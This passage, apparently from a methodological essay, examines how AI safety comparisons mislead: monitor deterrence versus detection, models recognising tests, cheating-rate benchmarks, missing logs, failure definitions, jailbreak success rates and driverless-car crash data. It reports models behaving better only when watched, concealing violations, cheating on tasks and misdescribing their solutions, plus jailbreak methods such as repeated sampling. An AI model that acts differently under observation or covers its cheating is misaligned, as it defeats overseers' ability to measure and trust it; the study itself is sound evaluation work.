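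In a hypothetical experiment, an agent breaks a rule in 100 of 1,000 runs when it has no reason to think anyone is watching, and in 60 when it is told about a monitor. A routine check of the log finds half the violations, and the monitor finds 90%.

| | Found by routine check | Found by monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent not told of monitoring | 50 | 90 |
| Agent told of monitoring | 30 | 54 |

The company would normally compare the top-left cell with the bottom-right one. Recorded violations rise from 50 to 54, so monitoring appears useless or slightly harmful, although it has prevented 40% of violations. With all four cells, the company can separate the two effects. Recorded violations fall by 40% down each column because of deterrence and rise by 80% across each row because of increased detection.

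The company can do this with two sets of runs instead of four. It can save complete logs from both arms, tell only one arm's agents about the monitoring, and run the monitor over all the logs afterwards. This works for a monitor that only observes. A monitor that interrupts the agent also changes what happens next, so the company would have to test the interruptions separately.

A harder problem is that agents told about monitoring might break the rule just as often but conceal 40% of the violations from both the routine check and the monitor. The table would look the same. To tell deterrence from concealment, the company needs evidence the agent cannot influence, such as a comparison of protected files before and after each run.

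Deterrence is a realistic possibility for current models. *why do models task game*, an investigation of models that exploit the letter of a task, found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's behaviour depended causally on its beliefs about oversight and the grader's capability. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can amplify the difference in behaviour between monitored and unmonitored episodes. A model with that tendency could look much safer in any experiment where it can tell that a monitor is present, but the improvement might last only as long as the monitoring.

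### When training improves test recognition

Training can also make a model better at recognising when it is being tested. If the model behaves well only because it recognises the test, every label may be correct and the measurement non-differential, but it would be a mistake to apply the result to ordinary use.

Suppose a model fails in 2% of the tests it recognises as tests and in 12% of those it does not. Safety training raises the share of tests it recognises from 20% to 80%. Its failure rate in testing falls from 10% to 4%, a 60% reduction, even though its behaviour in either situation has not changed. In ordinary use, where it never thinks it is being tested, it fails 12% of the time both before and after training.

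In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across their tests. But the researchers also altered the model's reasoning about whether it was being tested and, as *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports, found that such reasoning itself reduced covert actions. Part of the measured drop may therefore have come from the model recognizing the tests. The finding does not show how large that part is, and the training may also have made the model more honest in general.

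Models' recognition that they are being tested seems to grow as a by-product of other training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a study of successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model. Mentions of being tested were negligible after initial training on text and common after training on example answers. They became rarer after training on preferences between answers, then rose again with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. An experiment that compares a model before and after one of these stages may therefore also compare two levels of test recognition.

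In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and considered anti-scheming training as a case. The framework could help distinguish reward for acting honestly from reward for noticing a test. The two may produce the same score, but they favour different traits, and only honesty would carry over to situations that do not look like tests.

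Discarding runs in which the model says it is being tested can make the comparison between arms worse. In *Training Natural Schemers*, the base model and a control mentioned a test in 6% to 23% of episodes, while the model trained to scheme and its later versions did so in at most 1%. Discarding these runs could remove nearly a quarter of one arm and almost nothing from the other. It can also miss runs in which the model recognizes a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites evidence that training on documents about how evaluations work makes models score as safer without any mention of a test.

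It is better to vary the cue deliberately and compare the same tasks with and without it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) did this with harmful requests to 35 open models. The models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it said the situation was real. Because saying the situation was real also lowered compliance, the results can't be explained simply by models behaving well in tests and badly elsewhere. The paper also compared several measures of test awareness. Most were only weakly linked, but there was a strong negative correlation between how well a model recognises tests and how well it resists this kind of framing.

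The size of these effects depended on the scoring method. The figures above come from a language model that judged the answers. When Nayan and colleagues instead searched the answers for keywords, compliance was 17.9% for the original requests and between 17.3% and 17.4% for the two altered versions. An experimenter who used only the keyword search would have concluded that the cues had almost no effect on compliance.

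A model can behave worse when it recognises a test, so experimenters cannot assume that recognition always makes it look better. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* recounts Google DeepMind research in which Gemini recognised that a scenario was artificial. When Gemini interpreted the scenario as a puzzle or a capability challenge, it chose unethical actions more often.

Another remedy is to make tests resemble ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier OpenAI model and had a new model write the next reply. The new model showed signs of recognising a test about as often as it did in real use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the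 change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

The same graders labelled replies from before and after release. Since both sets came from the same model, the graders were more likely to make equal errors on them than on replies from two different models. Even with realistic conversations, the simulation predicted only 1.7 cases of one form of reward hacking per 100,000 replies, while 35.2 occurred. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest prediction errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, particularly in the tools available to the model.

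### Do the newest models cheat less?

In early December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat far less than others. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the safety company Gray Swan publishes its own tests of AI models. Its reward-hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

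Those models come from different companies. Between generations of one company's models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% and its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 4.1% (interval 1.2% to 7.8%). If false alarms were negligible and both models cheated equally often, the test would have to detect cheating by Opus 5.5 less than a third as often as cheating by Opus 5. Such a gap is possible but would be surprising, especially where cheating leaves a physical trace. In one scenario, an agent deleted a large file that another team was using, and a program can check whether the file still exists regardless of what the agent writes.

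Detection is harder to equalise when someone has to read the agent's work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that, on a separate benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5. When peralice skimmed the runs that the grader had flagged, the model's explanations were so convincing that the flags at first seemed to be false alarms. A closer look showed that the explanations misdescribed the solutions, so a reader in a hurry would have missed the newer model's cheating.

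Researchers can reduce this problem by building shortcuts into a test and using a program to detect when a model takes them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adapts a set of computer tasks in this way because human readers and model judges can both be unreliable. The program measures old and new models the same way, but only for the shortcuts it covers. If a newer model tends to use subtler shortcuts, its recorded rate of shortcut use will fall further than its true rate.

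Test recognition is a more serious worry for comparisons between model generations. In one task with a tempting shortcut, peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The cheating rate of the older Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%, while that of Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%. With the same grader, the newer model therefore appears to cheat 40% less often than the older one without the line, and 87% less often with it.

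The added line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating by a larger proportion than the whole recorded difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but a model can still recognise an unfamiliar test as a test. peralice's evidence is tentative because it comes from a few days' work and the added line was tried on only one task. Even without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor. But it still exploited accidental flaws in an ordinary programming task, and peralice's impression was that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5.

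## Unequal logging and missing records

One arm often has fuller records than the other, or loses more of them. Most of the comparisons so far were made on the assumption that every run leaves a record and that both arms leave the same kind.

Suppose a company tests whether an AI assistant makes its staff more likely to mishandle customers' private data. Staff with the assistant leave a transcript of every request. Staff without it make phone calls and use search engines, and leave little besides the finished document. A reviewer can find a customer's address pasted into a chat but not one read out over the phone, so the assistant would probably look worse than it is.

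Records can also go missing more often in one arm. For example, if the safeguard makes more runs time out, and the logging program saves its file only when a run finishes normally, the arm with the safeguard will have more runs with no record.

Even when the logs are complete, the same metric can count different things in each arm. Suppose the engineers report failures per logged action, and the log counts the safeguard's checks as actions. Each arm has 60 failures and 20,000 commands, but the arm with the safeguard also logs 10,000 checks. Its rate is 2 failures per 1,000 actions, compared with 3 in the other arm, so the safeguard appears to prevent a third of failures even though it prevents none.

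### METR's developer experiment

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into several of these problems when it tried to measure how much AI tools speed up programmers. It studies this partly because faster programming could accelerate AI research. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's first experiment. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. The developers reported how long each task took.

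A second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results the following February.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

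Both newer intervals include zero. METR believes AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but considers these data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

Timekeeping was part of the problem. By then many developers were using agents, and they often worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran. Some told METR that this made it hard to report how long the original task had taken. This difficulty arises only in the arm where AI is allowed.

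The direction of the error depends on what the developer records. A task might take 60 minutes by hand but, with an agent, 30 minutes of the developer's attention and 40 minutes of waiting, which the developer spends on something else. Reporting all 70 minutes makes AI look 17% slower, while reporting only 30 makes it look twice as fast. People probably remember when they started and finished better than they remember the gaps, so they would tend to include the gaps and understate the speedup, but this is a guess.

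Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of them. If they mostly gave up on tasks that are slow by hand, the remaining tasks make working without AI look quicker than it is. Suppose a developer has ten tasks to do without AI, half of which would take one hour and half three, and that AI halves the time each kind of task takes. The true average falls from two hours to one with AI. If the developer abandons three of the long tasks, the average without AI drops to about 1.6 hours, and the 50% saving looks like 36%. Abandoning short, tedious tasks would make the saving look larger than it is.

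Filling such gaps with an average does not help much. In the first experiment, some tasks never got through code review, so Becker and colleagues filled in the missing post-review time with the average for the same arm. Other methods gave similar results in that experiment. But an arm's average comes from the tasks that developers finished, so it can't correct for developers abandoning the slowest ones.

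Developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work differed between the arms, for example in how many tests they wrote. The task times understate AI's benefit if developers wrote more tests with it, and overstate the benefit if they accepted worse code.

METR considers all these problems less serious than selection. A growing share of developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the selection worse. All of this happened before tasks were randomly assigned, so the tasks in the two arms were still comparable. But the study was missing the people and tasks that AI helps most, so METR thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound. The problems with timekeeping and unfinished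 tasks arose after assignment, so they can bias the result even for the tasks in the study.

Screen recordings could settle some timekeeping questions, since they cover both arms in the same way. In the first experiment, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of recordings, 29% of the total time worked, in steps of about ten seconds. Agent transcripts would be easier to collect and more detailed, but they exist only in the arm where AI was allowed.

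### A defect in every arm and a defect in one

A fault in the records does less damage to a comparison if it affects both arms equally. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, give examples of faults that do and faults that do not, all from software for training simulated cars. They were studying a bonus that rewards a driving agent according to how safe a vision model rates the scene.

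Tetteh and Fleming meant to test their agents on scenarios they had never seen. But the software wrapped large scenario numbers back to the start of the list, so that scenario 10,007 became scenario 7, which was in the training set. This happened in every arm. In their main comparison, agents trained with the vision model's score replaced by a fixed number had catastrophes in 17.6% of test episodes, against 28.1% for agents trained without the bonus. They conclude that the differences between arms stand, although the rates are too optimistic. That seems right for familiar scenarios, but the gap on new scenarios could be different if one way of training encourages more memorising than another.

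The logging defect was worse. Researchers often judge such agents by their return, the total reward they collect. In nine runs on a racing task, the training bonus made up 99.1% to 99.8% of the logged return, so the logged figure was more than 100 times what the agent had earned by driving. The log of an agent trained without the bonus doesn't include one, so anyone who compared the logs would have seen an enormous apparent improvement. When Tetteh and Fleming removed the bonus, the recalculated returns overlapped with those of agents that had never received it.

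Some defects could either add noise or bias the comparison, depending on how the researchers organise the work. Replaying a run gave identical results in all five attempts on the original type of hardware, and in none of seven attempts on other types. This dependence on hardware would mostly add noise if the researchers spread both arms across the same machines, but it could bias the comparison if each arm had its own machines.

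### Automated cars and human drivers

The best-documented case of unequal reporting is the comparison of automated cars with human drivers. The groups are not randomised, and their crash records come from different systems. Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes of their automated vehicles. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn that data collected to monitor companies do not automatically support comparisons, because the reporting rules determine which events are recorded.

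Until June 2025, those rules covered any physical contact, so companies had to report even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Human drivers generally have to tell the police only about crashes that cause injury or damage above a threshold, typically $1,000, and many don't report even those. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a road-safety research institute funded by US insurers. The newer rules have similar damage thresholds for companies, but IIHS expects companies to keep reporting more fully than private drivers because breaking the rules is a business risk. A light bump can also exceed the threshold if it breaks an expensive sensor.

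In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) tried to make the records comparable for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, ignoring the costly sensors and the company name on the side of the car. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in that period.

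| | Crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo driverless, all crashes in the sample | 372 | 7.4 |
| Waymo driverless, "yes" or "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers, reported to police | 901,525 | 4.06 |

Waymo's crash rate is therefore either 83% higher than that of human drivers or 68% lower, depending on which of its crashes count. The 68% figure depends on the researchers' judgement of which crashes were serious enough to report, but only a large error would reverse the result. For the two rates to match, about 203 of the 372 crashes would have to qualify, more than three times as many as the researchers counted.

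Teoh and colleagues also checked their judgements against signs of police involvement. Across all companies, the records showed such signs for 68% of the crashes they had coded "yes", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 16% of those coded "no". They conclude that they may have counted too many crashes as reportable. But they had coded 577 crashes "no", so the percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 crashes altogether, more than the 159 they had coded "yes" or "maybe". Police might take an interest in a minor bump because it involves a driverless car, so the check does not show which way the judgements erred.

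Waymo's own analysis, *Safety Impact*, mostly leaves out minor crashes by concentrating on those with injuries or airbag deployments. It covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The human figure includes an adjustment for injury crashes that go unreported, estimated nationally at 32%. If Waymo made this adjustment by dividing by 0.68, police records alone would give about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the reduction would still be 74%.

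Waymo does not adjust for underreporting in crashes where an airbag deployed (82% fewer) or someone was seriously injured (95% fewer). If human drivers failed to report any of these crashes, Waymo's true advantage would be larger. Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not suit the cities where it operates and that it can't easily give the estimate a margin of error. Lin and colleagues note that an operator has the best data for this kind of study but also an interest in the result. Waymo bases its counts on public crash reports, so others can check them.

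Insurance claims are another record of crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers overall. Claims against a driver come from the other party, so they depend less on whether the driver or company reports the crash. People may be more willing to claim against a large company, but that would make the measured reduction smaller. These records have different weaknesses and all show a large reduction, so unequal reporting is unlikely to explain it.

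A similar record can still mean different things for the two groups. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Companies tow an automated car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. Damage can't explain the difference, because the automated car was usually standing still when the other vehicle hit it. When Jang treated any towing as a sign of a serious crash, reversing accidents made up 10.3 times as large a share of serious crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only towing of the other vehicle, no serious reversing accidents remained.

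### How far missing records could change a result

Police files do not show how many crashes by human drivers are missing. But experimenters know how many runs they started, so they can calculate the most that the missing runs could change the result. In this invented example, the safeguard arm has lost three times as many records as the control arm.

| | Control | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Runs started | 1,000 | 1,000 |
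| Runs logged | 950 | 850 |
| Failures in the log | 57 | 34 |
| Failure rate among logged runs | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Rate if no missing run failed | 5.7% | 3.4% |
| Rate if every missing run failed | 10.7% | 18.4% |

The safeguard appears to prevent a third of failures, but without an assumption about the missing runs, the engineers can't tell whether it helps or harms. The true failure rate could be anywhere from 5.7% to 10.7% in the control arm and from 3.4% to 18.4% in the treatment arm, so the safeguard might have lowered the rate by as much as 7.3 percentage points or raised it by as much as 12.7.

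These ranges assume the measuring chain labelled every logged run correctly, and they don't account for chance variation. Even if the missing runs were no different from the rest, z for the logged difference would be about 1.9, just short of the conventional threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance.

The width of each range is the share of runs that are missing, so the range for the difference is 5 + 15 = 20 points wide. Even a small share of missing logs is a serious problem when failures are rare. If an agent fails in 0.5% of logged runs and 1% of the logs are missing, the missing runs could contain more failures than all the logged runs.

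Assuming that every missing run failed is extreme, and the treatment arm would match even the lowest possible control rate if only 23 of its 150 missing runs had failed. That is about 15%, nearly four times the failure rate in its logged runs. Such a rate would be very unlikely if a full disk deleted logs at random, but it is quite possible if the logs are missing because long, difficult runs timed out. Counting all the missing runs as successes or all as failures, as some failure definitions do automatically, reports only one end of each range and hides the uncertainty.

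Partial logs can narrow the ranges. Suppose start-up messages show that 100 of the 150 missing treatment runs stopped before the agent issued a command. Those runs can't contain a forbidden command, so the highest possible rate in the treatment arm falls from 18.4% to 8.4%. The two ranges still overlap, but a large harmful effect is no longer possible.

### What reading the logs can recover

Surviving logs can reveal faults that don't show in the scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from several evaluation groups. Some agents had copied a solution from a project's saved history instead of working it out. A scoring bug had made one model look 16% worse than it was. On some benchmarks, faulty tool use accounted for at least half of the failed tasks. When time limits cut runs short, small gains in efficiency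 produced large differences in accuracy. Any of these problems could affect one arm more than the other, especially the time limits, since a safeguard usually adds time to a run.

Researchers need more than a list of the agent's actions to find such faults. Kirgis and colleagues propose logging the instructions and settings the agent received, each of its steps with any error messages, and its final answer. They also propose keeping the grader's input, rules and decision. Without the grader's records, a reader might be unable to tell an agent's mistake from a scoring mistake.

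Kirgis and colleagues accept that the methods for reading logs are imperfect, and they don't claim that reading logs is sufficient. For rare events such as a deleted database, they recommend a search that misses as few cases as possible, because people can easily remove the false alarms by hand. This works well for finding incidents, but comparing two arms also requires the search to be equally thorough in both, which is difficult when one arm's logs contain more text.

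Readers cannot recover an event that nobody logged, and the author of a record can influence what they find in it. Jang had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read companies' written accounts of crashes. In 26 crashes, a separate record of where the vehicles touched showed that the automated car had struck the other one. The model identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of them. Although instructed to rely on the points of contact, it tended to follow the company's account. Jang therefore used the contact record for the main estimate of how often automated cars hit others. In another 20 crashes, out of 112 in which an airbag had deployed, the model classified the crash as too minor to report to the police because the company's account did not mention the airbag.

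Jang also edited 50 of the accounts to test how the model judged severity. Adding an injury, an airbag or the arrival of the police made the model rate the crash as more serious in at least 94% of cases, as it should. But edits that should have made no difference changed the rating about 18% of the time. Changing only the company's name changed it in 14% of cases, though some of those changes may be random variation between readings.

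## Failure definitions that differ between arms

Even with complete logs from both arms, researchers have to decide which events count as failures. The definition has to cover crashes, refusals, repeated attempts and time limits, as well as how a program extracts the agent's answer and how to treat nonsensical output.

The definition of failure can decide the result. Suppose engineers have a complete and accurate record of 1,000 runs in each arm. In the control arm, the agent does forbidden damage in 80 runs, and another 20 runs crash. In the treatment arm, the agent does forbidden damage in 40 runs, the safeguard blocks a forbidden command in another 50, and another 160 crash before the agent tries anything forbidden.

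| What counts as a failure | Control | Treatment | Apparent effect of safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | 8.0% | 4.0% | Halves failures |
| Damage, leaving out crashed runs | 8.2% | 4.8% | Cuts failures by 42% |
| Damage or a blocked attempt | 8.0% | 9.0% | Raises failures by an eighth |
| Damage or a blocked attempt, leaving out crashed runs | 8.2% | 10.7% | Raises failures by 31% |
| Damage or a crash | 10.0% | 20.0% | Doubles failures |

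Each of these rules is defensible and applies to both arms in the same words. An engineer who chose among them after seeing the table could report almost any result.

### When two success rates are comparable

Researchers often test a model's safety with jailbreaks, which are prompts or settings meant to make it comply with harmful requests. A jailbreak's attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which it works. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) examines when two such rates are comparable.

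Chouldechova and colleagues argue that when researchers say an attack scoring 65% is better than one scoring 40%, they are making a claim about more than the requests in the test. Each rate therefore serves as an estimate of an underlying probability of success. That probability depends on what counts as a harmful output, which requests matter, what the attacker can do, and how the researchers turn several attempts into one verdict. Comparing the rates supports the claim only if comparing the underlying probabilities would support it, a condition that Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Each rate must also be a valid measurement of its own probability. They argue that these two conditions are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison.

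Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate incoherence with a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. No sample size would make that comparison valid. Medical researchers would hardly make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues found close equivalents in well-known papers on jailbreaking.

Huang and colleagues reported that an attack called Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests to Meta's Llama 2 13B model, against 31% for an older attack, GCG. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. For each request, Huang and colleagues tried 49 settings, drew eight outputs from each, and used a scoring model to select the most promising of the 392. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to the request. Huang and colleagues ran this search for 500 steps and then drew a single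 output. The 89% is therefore roughly the chance that at least one of 392 outputs succeeds, while the 31% is the chance that a single output does. If each output had a 1% chance of succeeding, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

A determined attacker can try 392 times, so the 89% may be worth knowing, but comparing it with the result of a single GCG attempt is a mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest testing 392 of the strings GCG produces during its search, so that both attacks get the same number of attempts. Matching the attacks on compute would also be coherent, and might give a different answer, because GCG's search itself uses a lot of compute.

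Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attacks has a similar flaw. Each attack got about 50 attempts per request, while the baseline, the harmful request with no attack added, got one. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same plain requests 50 times each, with the model's randomness set high, at least one output succeeded for 83% of them. In Chu and colleagues' comparison, the best attack reached 88% and most of the others were below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but many elaborate attacks may work no better than repeating the plain request.

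Comparisons can also be invalid when the underlying probabilities match, because the judge's error rates are unequal or the requests are badly chosen. Chu and colleagues reported that attacks overcame OpenAI's ban on political activities more than 80% of the time with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven requests were borderline and two were plainly harmless. Many asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write talking points for a speech, so a simple "yes" might count as a successful attack. If attacks succeed more often on political requests than on requests about crime, the reason may only be that the political requests were milder.

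### More attempts, more failures

False alarms accumulate too, as with the attack that tries up to 10,000 versions of a request. If a judge's false-alarm rate per output is f, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in k attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Attempts per task | Harmless system flagged, f = 1% | Harmless system flagged, f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
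| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 392 | 98.1% | 32.4% |

A judge that is right about 99% of harmless outputs would flag a harmless system at least once on about two tasks in five if the system had 50 attempts at each. An equally harmless system in the other arm with one attempt per task would be flagged on about 1% of tasks, so it would look almost 40 times safer.

Independent errors are the worst case, because the flagged share grows more slowly with additional attempts when some tasks confuse the judge more than others. At the opposite extreme, 1% of tasks fool the judge every time and the rest never do, so the flagged share stays at 1% for any number of attempts. Real judges probably fall between the two, since they tend to repeat their mistakes on similar text.

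The number of attempts can differ between arms even if no one intends it. Suppose every run lasts an hour and the agent has a 1% chance of breaking a rule each time it attempts the task. Without the safeguard, it makes ten attempts, and 9.6% of runs contain a violation. The safeguard's checks slow it to six attempts, and the figure drops to 5.9%. The safeguard appears to prevent 39% of failures, although the risk per attempt is unchanged. That reduction is real for a business that stops the agent after an hour, but it may vanish if the business lets the agent work until the job is done.

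Even if both arms get the same number of attempts per task, the share of tasks with at least one failure can mislead when the treatment changes how failures are spread over tasks. Suppose the agent fails 20% of attempts in both arms. In the control arm, it always fails on a fifth of the tasks and never on the others, so the share of tasks with at least one failure is still 20% after 49 attempts. In the treatment arm, it has a 20% chance of failing each attempt on every task, so nearly every task has had a failure after 49 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues observed a milder version of this in Llama 2. Raising the model's randomness left the attack success rate for single outputs at around 20%, except at the highest settings, but raised the share of requests with at least one success in 49 outputs, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Huang and colleagues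 had interpreted the higher rates as evidence that some settings make a model more vulnerable, which is true when an attacker can query the model repeatedly but mostly untrue for a single output.

### Changes in the question and changes in the model

A treatment can also change the test the model takes. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same safety questions directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work into several steps. The questions covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Gringras first described the study, with 62,808 observations, in a February 2026 post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. The October revision of the paper reports 60,112 observations and changes several results.

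Two of the scaffolds each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 percentage points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had declared negligible in advance. Another scaffold, map-reduce, which splits a question among several copies of the model and combines their answers, lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1).

Map-reduce had changed the questions, so this result may not show a loss of safety. Many questions were multiple choice, and the splitting step usually dropped the options. Gringras examined 150 cases, of which 75 had options before the split. No more than five of those still had them in the text that reached any given copy of the model. The copies therefore answered an open question, and a final step turned their answers back into a choice.

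Gringras asked five models the same questions with and without answer options to see how much the format mattered. Without the options, scores rose by 19.6 points for sycophancy and 4.8 for social bias, fell by 9.2 points on general knowledge, and hardly changed on facts about AI. The February post had reported a 16.2-point gap for social bias.

These gaps could come from the scoring as well as from the questions, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a model judged the open ones. The February post argues that the judge can't simply have been lenient, because scores on the two sets of factual questions would then have risen too. That rules out general leniency, but the judge could still have been lenient about bias and sycophancy in particular. In the revised paper, Gringras attributes the gaps to the whole procedure of asking and scoring, not to any change in the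 models' underlying safety.

Holding the question format fixed gives a cleaner test of scaffolding. Gringras gave the whole question to three copies of a model and combined their answers. With multiple-choice questions, 772 of 1,100 answers were satisfactory both with and without this scaffold. With open questions, the counts were 837 with it and 843 without. Combining answers seems harmless, but each copy saw the full question, so this is little evidence about the effect of splitting it. The February post reports that putting the options back into map-reduce recovered 40% to 89% of the lost score, so some of the loss may come from splitting itself.

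Other results look more like changes in behaviour. According to the February post, a chain of steps with neutral instructions barely affected social bias scores. When Gringras changed only the instructions, telling the model to check its answer for bias, scores fell by 2.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 22 points for a Mistral model. The questions and scoring were the same, so the models must have answered differently.

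A large change on one test is harder to classify. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The missing options could explain Llama 4's improvement, since removing them raised sycophancy scores on average. They could explain Opus 4.6's drop only if removing them affects the two models in opposite ways.

Scoring rules nearly produced false findings. A bug in the program that extracted multiple-choice answers created a 48-point gap on one benchmark, and the scores looked normal until Gringras read the responses beside them. Counting refusals by keyword instead of using a model judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Gringras also used Opus 4.6 to build much of the testing software, which could have favoured that model in ways that are hard to detect. The result for map-reduce held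 without that model.

The February post says that a joint test by the American, British and Singaporean governments' AI safety institutes prompted the study. According to the post, the institutes got different results from the same model, traced the difference to output parsing and length limits, noted the finding and moved on. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) gives the same cause. The scores had differed by more than 5 points. After the correction, Singapore's rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%. But the test consisted of school mathematics problems and did not measure safety. The institutes also did more than the post describes. They shared code and logs, corrected the discrepancy and discussed registering their methods in advance.

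Using the same length limit in every arm can still favour one of them. If a safeguard makes a model write out its reasons, more of its answers will hit the limit before they reach a conclusion, so the result will depend on how the experiment scores unfinished answers.

### Leaving out incoherent answers

Researchers often discard answers that make no sense. This is reasonable, because nonsense can confuse a judge. It is especially common in work on emergent misalignment, where training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly more widely, since that training can also make the model write less coherently. Huang and colleagues found that their judge counted some outputs containing only technical markers as successful attacks, so they filtered those outputs out.

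A problem arises when one arm produces more incoherent answers than the other. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 questions are provocative, and a model gives harmful answers to half of them. Further training leaves the harmful answers unchanged but makes the model incoherent on half of the 800 ordinary questions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
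| Incoherent answers | 0 | 400 |
| Harmful answers | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful share of all answers | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful share of coherent answers | 10% | 16.7% |

Excluding incoherent answers makes the model look two-thirds more harmful, because all the excluded answers were to ordinary questions. Both arms began with the same questions, but excluding answers after the treatment had taken effect left the arms with different sets.

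Keeping every answer in the denominator does not always help. Suppose the training instead garbles half of the answers to provocative questions and leaves answers to ordinary questions alone. Harmful answers fall from 100 to 50, which is 5% of all answers and 5.6% of coherent ones, so the model looks much safer under either rule. But its coherent answers to provocative questions are as likely to be harmful as before. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to know how many answers in each arm were incoherent and which kinds of question they came from.

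### Agents that are too weak to fail

An agent that crashes or gets lost early has few opportunities to do harm, and many definitions of failure count its run as safe. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 control runs reach a point where the agent could delete a protected file, and it does so in 120. A safeguard causes so many errors that only 500 of 1,000 runs reach that point, and the agent deletes the file in 75. The failure rate falls from 12% to 7.5%, but among runs that reach that point, it is 15% in both arms. If staff restart stalled runs until they reach that point, the agent will delete the file in about 15% of tasks with or without the safeguard.

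The 15% can mislead, just as discarding runs that time out can, because the safeguard may remove the harder tasks from the treatment arm. The engineers could avoid this by starting every run at the dangerous point, but then they would not learn how often agents reach it.

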